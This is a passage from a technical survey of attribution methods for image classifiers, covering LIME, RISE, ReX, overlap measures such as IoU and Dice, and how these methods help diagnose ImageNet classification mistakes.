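Here $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it isn't. The weight $w_j$ estimates how much that superpixel adds to the probability. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) points out that LIME never refines its initial division of the image into superpixels. If one superpixel covers both the wolf's legs and the grass between them, LIME can't separate the two. It cites a study of brain scans in which LIME's results were worse because the superpixels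 had no medical meaning.

RISE does without superpixels. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average probability of the class over the masks that leave the pixel visible:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\big]$$

where $M$ is a random mask and $x \odot M$ is the masked image. Suppose the probability of "ox" is 0.8 whenever the ox is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and that half of the masks show the ox. The ox's pixels then have a value of 0.8. A patch of sky that plays no part in the answer has a value of 0.45, because half of the masks that show it also show the ox. The threshold for the model region therefore has to lie well above zero. With too few masks, chance can also give the sky a value above 0.45, which makes the maps noisy. In the timings by Chockler and colleagues, RISE took about 10 seconds per image, compared with about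 4 for LIME and almost no time for Grad-CAM.

To avoid this repetition, some researchers trained a second network to produce the masks. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) describes one that returns a mask for every class in a single pass. Its training relies on the correct labels and on the assumption that the classifier performs very well on the training images. This could be a problem for explaining mistakes, because the second network may learn where an ox or a wolf usually is rather than what misled the classifier.

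### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

Kelly and colleagues find their minimal sufficient pixel sets with ReX, a program that returns a map as well as a set. In symbols, it looks for a set $S$ such that

$$\hat{c}(x_S) = \hat{c}(x), \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{c}(x_T) \neq \hat{c}(x) \ \text{ for every smaller set } T \subset S$$

Here $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ set to the baseline value, and $\hat{c}$ is the network's top label. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so ReX approximates the answer. Chockler and colleagues describe the algorithm as follows.

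1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Make a masked copy of the image for each combination of rectangles. There are 15 combinations that show at least one rectangle. One of them is the whole image, which leaves 14 to test.
3. Run the network on the copies and keep the combinations that still produce the original label.
4. Give each rectangle a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that needs it.
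5. Divide the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeat the test. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
6. Repeat the whole process from 20 random starting divisions and average the results, so that no single division decides the outcome.
7. Rank the pixels by responsibility and add them to a blank image in that order until the original label returns.

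If one rectangle is enough by itself, its responsibility is 1. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), the smallest sufficient set has five parts, and each part has a responsibility of 1/5. If the evidence fills the left half of the image, the two rectangles on the left are both necessary and each scores 1/2. If ReX hid one of them while dividing the other, the network would no longer give the label, so ReX keeps one visible while it divides the other, then does the reverse.

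The result can be far more precise than a Grad-CAM map. For a photograph of a ladybird, the final set was less than 1% of the image. In another photograph, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus, and a ResNet still labels the image "bus". The highest responsibility was around the rear tyre, which was enough by itself to produce the label. A set based on the front tyre also needed a small piece of the rear one.

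The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the process takes about 6 seconds per image, including the last step. The set is always sufficient for the chosen baseline, but it may not be the smallest possible. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the network may give the label a very low probability from these pixels alone. The label only has to rank first, and with 1,000 classes a probability of a few percent can be enough. They avoid calling the sets explanations, because a few scattered pixels may mean little to a person.

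A sufficient set of pixels may also not be necessary. If pixels from the ox's head are enough for "ox", the network might still answer "ox" without them because the rest of the animal remains. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) therefore also uses complete explanations, which are minimal sets of pixels that produce the label by themselves and whose removal from the original image changes the label. Complete explanations are generally larger, but they better match the claim that the ox caused the mistake, because that claim implies the network would have answered differently without the ox.

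### When several regions are each enough

Most of these methods give each pixel or region one number, which can't show whether two pieces of evidence are each enough alone or only work together. Suppose one network gives "ox" a probability of 0.9 if the ox's head or its flank is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. A second network gives 0.9 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. Fitting LIME's formula to all four combinations, counted equally, gives the head and the flank a weight of 0.45 each in both networks. Occlusion does distinguish the networks, but its map for the first is blank, because the probability stays at 0.9 when only one part is covered.

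Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, search for the separate regions directly. They divide each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and look for small combinations that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence in the label. Their beam search builds several combinations in parallel. It starts from the patches that rank highest on an ordinary attribution map, tries adding patches to each combination, and keeps only the highest-scoring combinations for the next round. They set the patches outside a combination to zero or blur them heavily.

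A structured attention graph shows which combinations of image patches are sufficient for a network to classify an image with high confidence. Each sufficient combination sits at the top, and each level below it removes one more patch. The network's confidence is written next to each combination. A large drop in confidence from one level to the next shows that the removed patch mattered to that combination. For a photograph of a goldfinch, VGG produced the right label with high confidence from any one of three different regions.

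How many images have more than one sufficient region depends on what counts as a separate region. Shitole and colleagues ran the search on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. When regions could not share patches, their widest search found one sufficient region in 79% of images and two or more in about 18%. When two regions could share one patch, at least 31% of images had two or more. The study also reports an average of about two regions per image without overlap, but its percentages imply about 1.2. A safer conclusion is that a sizeable minority of images have several separate regions, and that most have only one that the search could find.

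When someone tests a suspected cause by covering the region a map highlights, the label can stay the same even if the map was right. For example, a map for "ox" may highlight the head, and the label may stay "ox" after the head is covered because the head and the flank are each sufficient for that label.

Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% rule because it doesn't require the label to come first. If a network originally gives "ox" a probability of only 0.3, a combination that gives "ox" 0.27 would pass, even if the network now gives "gray wolf" 0.6. ReX has the opposite weakness, because it requires the label to come first but accepts any confidence. Both problems are worth checking for when explaining mistakes, since the original confidence is often modest.

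### The baseline value

All the methods in this section except the plain gradient and Grad-CAM need a baseline. Besides zero and a blurred copy of the image, Sarpong and Commey list the average of the training data and a sample from it, but none of these choices simply removes information.

A black rectangle removes the colour of a wolf but hardly changes a black ox, and it adds four straight edges that the network may respond to. Setting pixels to zero often produces a dull average colour instead of black, because software usually subtracts the average colour of the training images before a photograph enters the network. Kelly and colleagues apply ReX's default value of zero after this subtraction. Shitole and colleagues used blurring to avoid sharp edges, but blurring preserves broad areas of colour. A blurred meadow is still green, so a network that associates green with oxen could still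 use it as evidence.

The baseline alone can even determine the result. If a network labels a completely grey image "ox", then the smallest set of pixels that produces "ox" against a grey background is empty. Chockler and colleagues' definition allows for this case, and the result is mathematically correct, but an empty set gives no information about the photograph.

A deeper problem is that masked images, like the one with the grey rectangle over the ox, lie outside the training distribution, the range of images the network learned from. Training does not constrain the network's output for a picture that is 95% grey with a few patches of fur, so a score may fall just because the image is unfamiliar, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn. Integrated gradients only partly avoids this problem, because its intermediate images are darkened versions of the photograph.

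Kelly and colleagues accept that virtually every image ReX tests is of this unfamiliar kind. They argue that the networks can handle masked images, because they still classify them sensibly and because the pixel sets ReX finds almost always overlap with the outline a person drew around the object. The second argument depends on the sets looking plausible to a person, so it is weakest for mistakes, where the evidence may lie outside the outline. Kelly and colleagues also suggest that the size of a network's pixel sets indicates how well it tolerates masking. If so, a small set may partly reflect that tolerance, as well as what the network uses in a normal photograph.

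One could instead fill the gap with something likely to be there. Sarpong and Commey describe this as taking the network's average output over all images that share the visible pixels. The filled images would look natural, but estimating what belongs in the gap is hard, and the average may not show which region the network used. If half of the ox is still visible, the gap would most likely be filled with the other half. The average would then be close to the output for the original image, even if the network relied entirely on the hidden part.

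### Which methods score best

Researchers usually compare methods with insertion and deletion tests. An insertion test starts from a baseline image and adds the photograph's pixels in the order of the attribution map, most important first. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability of the class rises early, so the area under the probability curve is large. A deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in the same order, and a small area is better because the probability should fall early.

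In a study whose final version appeared in 2026, Chockler and colleagues tested nine methods on several networks. They divided each curve by the network's original confidence, so an insertion score can exceed 1. The results for six of the methods on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Method | Share of image needed to recover the label | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
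|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Relevance propagation | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Integrated gradients came last on insertion and first on deletion among these six methods. Chockler and colleagues argue that the deletion test is misleading when an image has several sufficient regions. ReX found four such regions in a photograph of a starfish, and its deletion score was a poor 0.32 because the classifier kept the same label until all four were gone. If a method scatters its highest values over the whole image, deleting those pixels damages every region at once, so the method scores well. The argument is sound, but Chockler and colleagues designed ReX, and the first column measures what ReX is built to minimise.

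The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. With a vision transformer, Grad-CAM needed 63% of the image to recover the label, compared with 4.9% with the ResNet, and LIME scored higher than ReX on insertion (0.73 against 0.69). *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that a new variant of relevance propagation outperformed every method it was compared with on a vision transformer, including some designed for transformers. However, that comparison tested how well the maps locate objects, which is a measure of plausibility.

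In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most useful figures for explaining mistakes. They tested methods on 5,000 images that a ResNet-101 classified correctly and 2,000 that it got wrong. For the mistakes, they ran each method twice, once for the wrong label the network gave and once for the correct label it missed. The figures are the insertion scores, without the adjustment for confidence.

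| Method | Correct answers | Mistakes: wrong label given | Mistakes: correct label missed | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.09 | not given |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.09 | not given |
| RISE | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 | about 1,740 |
| PhaseWin | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 908 to 987 |

Greedy search divides the image into 50 regions, tests each one, keeps the region that helps most, and then tests all the others again. PhaseWin saves time by retesting only the promising ones. The two search methods also outperformed the other methods tested on two versions of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. These classification tests did not include Grad-CAM or ReX, so the two studies do not show which method is best overall.

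The search methods lead partly because they choose regions by almost the same criterion that the insertion and deletion tests measure, which is how much each region raises the class probability when it is visible and lowers it when it is hidden. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical requirements for a similar reason. They could not think of a test that would separate a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or from the side effects of altering the image.

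For example, at the best point of the greedy search, the ResNet-101 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.66, although it had missed that label when it saw the whole photograph. The photograph may have contained evidence for the correct label that something else outweighed, as the ox may have outweighed the wolf. But a search through combinations of 50 regions may also find an odd collage that happens to produce the label. Running the same search for a class absent from the photograph would help to distinguish these two explanations, because a high probability for that class could only come from the collage.

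## Defining the expected region and measuring the overlap

Once a method has returned a model region, someone has to decide which pixels a person would have used and then measure how far the two regions agree. Kelly and colleagues give an example in which the diagnosis depends on the choice of expected region. The best network from each of their five families classified a photograph officially labelled "grey fox" as "hyena". The minimal sufficient pixel sets for that answer lay around the middle and rear of the animal's body. None included the tail, whose black stripe and black tip are a clear sign of a grey fox to a person. The networks used the right part of the photograph if the expected region is a box around the whole fox, but not if it is the tail.

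The tail's absence from the sets is not strong evidence that the network failed to detect it. The sets only had to produce the label "hyena", so a tail that counts against that label would be left out even if the network had detected it.

### What each kind of human region records

A bounding box shows how far an object extends, but it also includes background near its corners, so a map that highlights the grass between a fox's legs counts as agreeing with the box. An outline excludes the grass, but both treat every part of the animal as equally important. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that scoring maps against outlines assumes an ideal map covers the whole object, when the classifier may need only the face.

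An outline can also be too small to include the context a person would use. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person may need to see a hockey player or an ice rink to know that a round black object is a puck. A network may use the rink for the same purpose, but every pixel it uses there counts as a mismatch.

Another option is to ask people which parts matter. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, showed ten people 100 ImageNet photographs from 20 categories. The participants used a stylus and tablet to circle the area most important for recognising the object, or the part they could not recognise it without. Adding up the ten drawings gives a graded mask, in which a pixel counts for more if more people circled it.

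The two halves of that instruction can lead to different regions. If a fox's face and tail are each enough to identify it, both are important, but the fox is still recognisable if only one is missing. None of the ten participants was an expert in any of the categories, so they also may not have known that the tail identifies a grey fox.

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected regions on a much larger scale with an online game called ClickMe. Players saw a photograph labelled with its category and painted over the most informative parts, while a network classified the object from little more than those parts. A round ended when the network was correct or after seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. The maps of animals nearly always emphasise the face, even for snakes, and those of vehicles emphasise the front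 and parts such as wheels and cockpits.

Players earned more points the sooner the network recognised the object, so they could have learned to mark what helps a network instead of what helps a person. Linsley and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the maps correlate strongly with those from an earlier version of the game played with a human partner.

Eye fixations record where people look, whether or not they use what they see there to name the object. Fixations are expensive to collect in large numbers, so the Salicon dataset instead tracks the mouse movements of people viewing 10,000 images with no particular task. A saliency algorithm, such as the one Li and colleagues treated as their human standard, measures only contrast within the photograph. A fox's black-tipped tail might therefore score high against snow and very low against dark undergrowth, although it is equally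 good evidence for a grey fox against both.

Even the regions that people mark as important have a drawback for explaining mistakes. Mohseni and Ragan's participants and the ClickMe players marked evidence for a label they already knew. To learn why a network labelled a grey fox "hyena", it would be more useful to ask people which parts of the image distinguish a grey fox from a hyena. Those parts could cover a much smaller region than the one that shows the animal is a fox.

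### The three measures of Shared Interest

Researchers usually inspect attribution maps one at a time, which is slow and makes it easy to pick out the striking cases. Boggust and colleagues developed Shared Interest so that they could sort thousands of images by how well the model region $S$ agrees with the expected region $G$. It uses three measures, all between 0 and 1:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

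IoU, or intersection over union, divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one of them. It reaches 1 only when the regions are identical. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the expected region that the model region covers. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the model region that lies inside the expected region. (The "saliency" in its name refers to the attribution map.)

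Any two of these numbers determine the third, as long as the regions overlap:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{SC}} + \frac{1}{\text{GTC}} - 1$$

IoU can therefore never be higher than the lower of SC and GTC. A low IoU may mean that the model region is in the wrong place, or that it is much smaller or much larger than the expected region. Telling these cases apart requires SC and GTC.

Mohseni and Ragan had already used the two coverage measures under their usual machine learning names, precision (SC) and recall (GTC). For an Inception network, LIME's regions had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58 against masks people had drawn. They took the low precision as a sign that LIME highlights irrelevant areas, though the network may have relied on those areas.

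### Eight patterns, four of them for mistakes

Boggust and colleagues combine the measures with whether the answer was correct, which gives eight patterns.

| Overlap | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

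They found these patterns by sorting examples by the measures, looking through them, and checking whether the same groups appeared with other data and networks. The image examples come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on photographs of dogs and vehicles. The expected region is the ImageNet bounding box. The model region is the five superpixels that, according to LIME, most supported the network's answer.

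In a confuser, the region the network used nearly coincides with the expected region, but the prediction is still wrong. For example, the network predicted "pickup" for a photograph of a truck clearing snow, which was labeled "snowplow". It also predicted "motor scooter" for a photograph labeled "moped", a mistake that Boggust and colleagues blame on an ambiguous label. The network used the right object in both cases, so comparing the regions can't explain the mistakes. The cause must be in the label or in how the network processed those pixels.

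In an insufficient subset, the model region is a small part of the expected region. Boggust and colleagues interpret this as the network relying too heavily on a few features. That suits one of their examples, where a small area of black and white spots led to the answer "dalmatian", but their main example is different. It shows two whippets sitting in a shopping cart, with the label "shopping cart". The network answered "whippet", and LIME highlighted the dogs' faces. The faces lie inside the cart's box but are not part of the cart, and "whippet" is a correct name for the dogs. If the expected region were an outline of the cart that left out the dogs, the two regions would barely overlap, and the same mistake would belong to the distractor pattern.

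The distractor pattern covers mistakes in which the model region mostly misses the expected one. In one case, the network predicted "church" for a photograph labelled "moped", and LIME highlighted a church in the background. In others, the region covers the wrong dog, or the snow in a photograph that the network classified as "arctic fox". These are the mistakes that comparing regions explains best, because the comparison identifies a specific object or piece of background that someone can cover up.

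In context confusion, the model region covers most of the expected region and much of its surroundings. The network classified a trailer truck beside a field as a harvester, and LIME highlighted both the truck and the field. A large vehicle next to a field could plausibly look like a harvester. However, the regions alone can't show whether the network would have recognised the truck without the field or called it a harvester on any road.

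Similar overlaps also occur when the network is right. The ResNet-50 recognised a tractor from its tyre, a streetcar from the car and its tracks, and a snowmobile from a helmet. The snowmobile photograph has a low IoU, like the moped and church photographs, so a low IoU alone doesn't establish the cause of a mistake.

*A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) roughly estimates how often mistakes come with a good overlap. It sorts images into only four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether the network's attention to the object was high or low. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, scores the attention from a copy of the image with everything blacked out except the areas Grad-CAM highlights. A ResNet-18 was wrong on 30.5% of the images, and more than half of those mistakes (17.5% of all images)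 had high attention. The share was also above half for the other three classification networks tested. These figures depend on the vision-language model's scores, but they suggest that in many mistakes the network uses the right region, as with the snowplow, rather than the wrong one, as with the church.

### A dermatologist and a researcher try the method

Boggust and colleagues also tried Shared Interest with two prospective users. One, a dermatologist, spent 30 minutes examining a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, with outlines of the lesions as the expected regions. The images in the human aligned group impressed the dermatologist at first. But in the sufficient context and distractor groups, the network often relied on the surrounding skin or on artefacts that occurred only with benign lesions. After seeing how many such images there were,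 the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model."

The dermatologist judged the context-dependent group differently. In these images, the network had used the lesion and some of the surrounding skin, which the measures count as a mismatch. But cancerous cells can extend beyond the pigmented border, and the dermatologist wondered whether the network was detecting subtle changes that doctors miss. If so, the mismatch would show that the outline was too narrow.

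The other user had helped to develop Sufficient Input Subsets, an attribution method that looks for small parts of an input that are enough for the answer. This researcher spent 45 minutes using Shared Interest to re-examine a network that predicts a reviewer's rating of a beer's appearance from the text of the review. The expected region was the passage that annotators had marked as describing appearance. Most reviews had a high SC, which the researcher found reassuring. From the groups, the researcher could also easily see that single words of praise such as "beautiful" were enough for a high predicted rating, even though they could equally describe the taste. Some reviews with no overlap had incomplete or incorrect annotations, which the researcher had never noticed when reading the same data unsorted.

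These two sessions are demonstrations with one person each, and their only comparison with working without the tool is the researcher's memory of the original analysis. Still, in both sessions a low score sometimes revealed a problem with the expected region rather than the network.

A third demonstration reverses the procedure. The user paints a region, and the program computes a gradient map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and lists the classes whose maps overlap most with the painted area. Painting a person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Painting a hand, for which ImageNet has no class, returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". To investigate a suspected distractor such as the church, a user could paint it and check whether "church" ranks near the top. However, the link between region and class is loose. When a user painted the face and body of an otterhound,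 the top three classes were all dog breeds, but none was "otterhound".

### Three mistakes worked by hand

Suppose an image has 100 cells, and the expected region is the 30 cells filled by an animal. A network mislabels the image. The table gives the measures for three possible model regions.

| Size of model region | Cells inside the animal | IoU | GTC | SC | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5/45 = 0.11 | 5/30 = 0.17 | 5/20 = 0.25 | Distractor |
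| 6 | 6 | 6/30 = 0.20 | 6/30 = 0.20 | 6/6 = 1.00 | Insufficient subset |
| 50 | 27 | 27/53 = 0.51 | 27/30 = 0.90 | 27/50 = 0.54 | Context confusion |

An SC of 0.25 is slightly worse than chance here. The animal fills 30% of the image, so 20 cells chosen at random would include six of its cells on average, and this region includes only five. SC therefore means little without the size of the expected region. If the animal filled 80% of the image, even a random region would have an SC of about 0.8.

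The six-cell region has a low IoU of 0.20. The distractor pattern formally requires only a low IoU, so the mistake fits two of the defined patterns at once. Checking SC first avoids this, because a mistake isn't a distractor if almost all of the model region lies inside the animal, however low the IoU.

The region of 50 cells is a borderline case. Its SC of 0.54 is low compared with its GTC of 0.90, but with a cut-off of 0.5, all three measures are high and the mistake is classed as a confuser. Boggust and colleagues set no universal cut-off for "high" and "low". They recommend choosing cut-offs from the distribution of scores in the data, so the same image could belong to different patterns in different datasets.

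The threshold that turns an attribution map into a region has an even larger effect. In the next table, only the threshold changes. The six highest-scoring cells are all on the animal, and so are 26 of the top 30. The top 70 include the whole animal.

| Threshold | Size of model region | Cells inside the animal | IoU | GTC | SC | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Insufficient subset |
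| Medium | 30 | 26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Confuser |
| Loose | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 | Context confusion |

The network is the same in all these rows, yet they could be read as three different diagnoses: it relied on too little of the animal, it used the right region and still failed, or the background caused the error. Boggust and colleagues also note that stricter thresholds tend to raise SC and lower GTC, provided the highest scores are on the expected object. They advise comparing scores only within one attribution method and one threshold rule.

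The common rules for choosing $S$ all have side effects. Keeping every pixel more than one standard deviation above the mean lets the size of the region vary from image to image. Keeping a fixed share, such as the top 25%, guarantees a low GTC whenever the animal fills most of the picture. Keeping as many pixels as the expected region contains makes $|S| = |G|$, so SC and GTC are always equal. Patterns that need one to be high and the other low then cannot occur, and every mistake has to be a confuser, a distractor or something in between. Using LIME's top five superpixels, as in the examples above, makes the size of the region depend on how LIME divided the photograph.

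The choice of attribution method can matter just as much. *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023) used Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions, to compute the measures on the 100 photographs that Mohseni and Ragan's participants had marked. It did this for two convolutional networks, EfficientNet and ResNet, and two vision transformers, CaiT and Swin.

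| Network | Mean IoU with XRAI | Mean IoU with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | 0.079 | 0.264 |

The Swin network came last under XRAI and first under Grad-CAM. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks agree more with people than transformers do under XRAI, and that the opposite holds under Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM claim is too strong, because CaiT, also a transformer, came last under that method. Anyone who had used only one method would have drawn a wrong, or at least unreliable, conclusion about Swin.

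### Dice, Hausdorff distance and rank correlation

Many studies report the Dice coefficient instead of IoU:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|G \cap S|}{|G| + |S|} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

For the three regions in the first table, Dice is 0.20, 0.33 and 0.68. Dice always ranks images in the same order as IoU, although the values differ. Neither measure depends on which region comes first, so both are suitable for comparing the regions used by two networks, when neither region is the standard. Kelly and colleagues use Dice for this purpose.

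Overlap measures can't express distance. If two regions share no pixels, Dice is 0 whether they are side by side or at opposite edges of the photograph. The Hausdorff distance fills this gap:

$$H(S, G) = \max\Big\{ \max_{s \in S}\, \min_{g \in G}\, d(s, g),\ \ \max_{g \in G}\, \min_{s \in S}\, d(s, g) \Big\}$$

where $d(s, g)$ is the distance between two pixels. To calculate it, take each pixel in one region, find the nearest pixel in the other, and note the distance. Then do the same in the other direction and keep the largest distance of all. In a photograph of a seashell, Kelly and colleagues found two networks whose pixel sets had a Dice coefficient of 0 and a Hausdorff distance of about 156, which confirmed that the sets were in different parts of the picture and not just next to each other.

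The Hausdorff distance keeps only the worst case, so one stray pixel can determine it. Suppose the 100 cells form a ten-by-ten square and the animal fills the top left corner, five cells wide and six high. If the model region is the animal plus one cell in the bottom right corner, Dice is 0.98, but the Hausdorff distance is 6.4 cells, about half the diagonal of the image. The distance can be large even when the overlap is large, as Kelly and colleagues also note, so it is best to report both.

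Rank correlation avoids thresholds altogether. It compares the order in which two maps rank the parts of an image. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of parts and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $i$. (This form assumes that there are no ties.) Suppose people rank four parts of the fox photograph in the order face, tail, body, grass, while a network's map ranks them body, face, tail, grass. The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and $\rho$ is $1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

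Comparing how the two maps rank pixels works well only if the human map is graded. A box gives every pixel one of two values, so thousands of pixels are tied. Even with graded maps, most of a typical photograph is irrelevant background, and the largely arbitrary ranking of its pixels can outweigh the ranking of the few that matter. Still, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) found graded masks with a threshold-free measure more effective than plain object outlines for evaluating attribution maps. Their dataset, *ML Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark*, includes a graded mask and an outline for each image, so others can score the same map against both.

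### Explanation alignment

The measures so far describe one image at a time. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, average them over a whole dataset to get a single score for a network:

$$\text{EA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is either the IoU for image $i$ or the Pointing Game result, which is 1 if the highest point of the attribution map falls inside the expected region and 0 otherwise. The Pointing Game needs no threshold and doesn't penalise a network for using only part of an object, but its result depends only on where the peak is.

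Bang and colleagues first tested the score on networks with a known flaw. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images in which the colour always matched the digit, and another on images with random colours. The expected region was the digit.

| Training images | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Peak on the digit | Peak on the square |
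|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

The flawed network was the more accurate of the two on test images with matching colours, but the position of its peak revealed the flaw. Its accuracy with random colours was still 46.1%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it had also learned a good deal about the digits. A measure based only on the peak would suggest that it had learned almost nothing about them.

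A more realistic test used photographs of faces, and the networks had to predict whether the person was smiling. In the training data for one network, black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. Its accuracy was 93.6% on test images with a similar bias and 66.2% on balanced ones. The expected region was the mouth, and the peak of this network's Grad-CAM map never fell there. For a network trained on balanced data, the peak fell on the mouth in 26.3% of the images. Bang and colleagues argue that the score can reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for. But even the network trained on balanced data peaked outside the mouth in almost three quarters of the images, and without the other network for comparison, that result could easily have looked like a sign of bias too.

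They also trained three networks on the balanced data, all with an accuracy of 92% to 93%. For one network, the peak fell on the mouth in 84% of images. For another, it fell on the mouth in only 0.2% and on the nose in 54%. For the third, it fell on the mouth in 39% and on the nose in 30%. When the expected region was the skin of the whole face, all three scored above 99%. The ranking of these networks therefore depends on which part of a smiling face someone chooses as the expected region. The three networks were replicates and still used different regions, which also matters for comparisons between architectures.

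Bang and colleagues computed the score for 195 ImageNet networks, using the ImageNet boxes. The two versions of the score ranked the networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.902. The attribution method made much more difference, with the average IoU ranging from 0 to 0.2 for gradient maps and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks on gradient maps, but Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups, because gradient maps of transformers tend to highlight rectangular patches. The researchers expected networks with higher scores to adapt better to a new set of images, but found no correlation.

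More accurate networks did not always have better alignment either. One convolutional network with an accuracy of 85% had an average IoU of 0.07, while a small one with an accuracy of 63% had 0.13. The small network's maps were less focused, and Bang and colleagues suspect that it had the higher IoU because ImageNet boxes tend to be large, so a spread-out map overlaps more with them. The average includes both correct and wrong answers, so a low value doesn't show that poor overlap is associated with mistakes. Computing the average separately for correct and wrong answers would be a simple way to check.

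## Errors caused by other objects and by backgrounds

When a model region misses the labelled object, it lies on another object or on the background. A region on another object may mean that the network's answer was right and the official label incomplete. A region on the background usually means that the network named something that isn't in the picture. In many other mistakes, the region is exactly where a person would expect it. Several teams have sorted large numbers of ImageNet errors by cause, mostly without computing maps, and their counts give an idea of how often each situation arises.

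### Photographs with several objects

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found that 2,156 of 10,000 ImageNet validation images contained objects from at least two classes. They took ten images from each of the 1,000 classes and combined each image's official label with the top five guesses of ten networks, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. Online workers judged whether the image contained each of these. A new group of workers then saw the most likely labels, picked one for every distinct object, and said which object was the main one.

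Top-1 accuracy was about 10% lower on these images for all the networks they tested. They then counted an answer as correct if it named any of the objects:

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i \in L_i]$$

where $L_i$ is the set of labels for the objects in image $i$. By this measure, the gap between images with one object and images with several almost disappeared. Suppose a network has a top-1 accuracy of 80% on images with one object and 70% on the others, but a multi-label accuracy of 80% on both. On the images with several objects, a third of its official errors are then valid answers.

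The map for a valid answer can look the same as the map for a failure. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph with the official label "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. If a network answers "barn", a faithful map will cover the barn and miss the ox, which fits the distractor pattern. The same is true of VGG-16's answer "ox" for the photograph of the wolf. It is therefore worth checking whether the network's label correctly names what is in the model region before blaming a distractor.

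Some objects are parts of others. Tsipras and colleagues treat a car and its wheel as two objects because ImageNet has classes for both. If a network answers "car wheel" for a photograph labelled as a car, its model region is a small area inside the expected region. The wheel is all the network needs to identify a car wheel, so the small region doesn't show that it relied on too few features, even though it looks like an insufficient subset.

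In 650 of the 2,156 images, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the official label. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, may also show a more prominent military uniform. Networks still gave the official label for these images much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned a quirk of the dataset: uniforms often appear in photographs labelled "pickelhaube", but spiked helmets do not often appear in photographs labelled "military uniform". A network that detects both is therefore more likely to be correct if it answers "pickelhaube". Its map will then miss what most people consider the main object, even though the answer matches the label. If it answers "military uniform" instead, it will be marked wrong for an answer most people would agree with.

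### Wrong and incomplete labels

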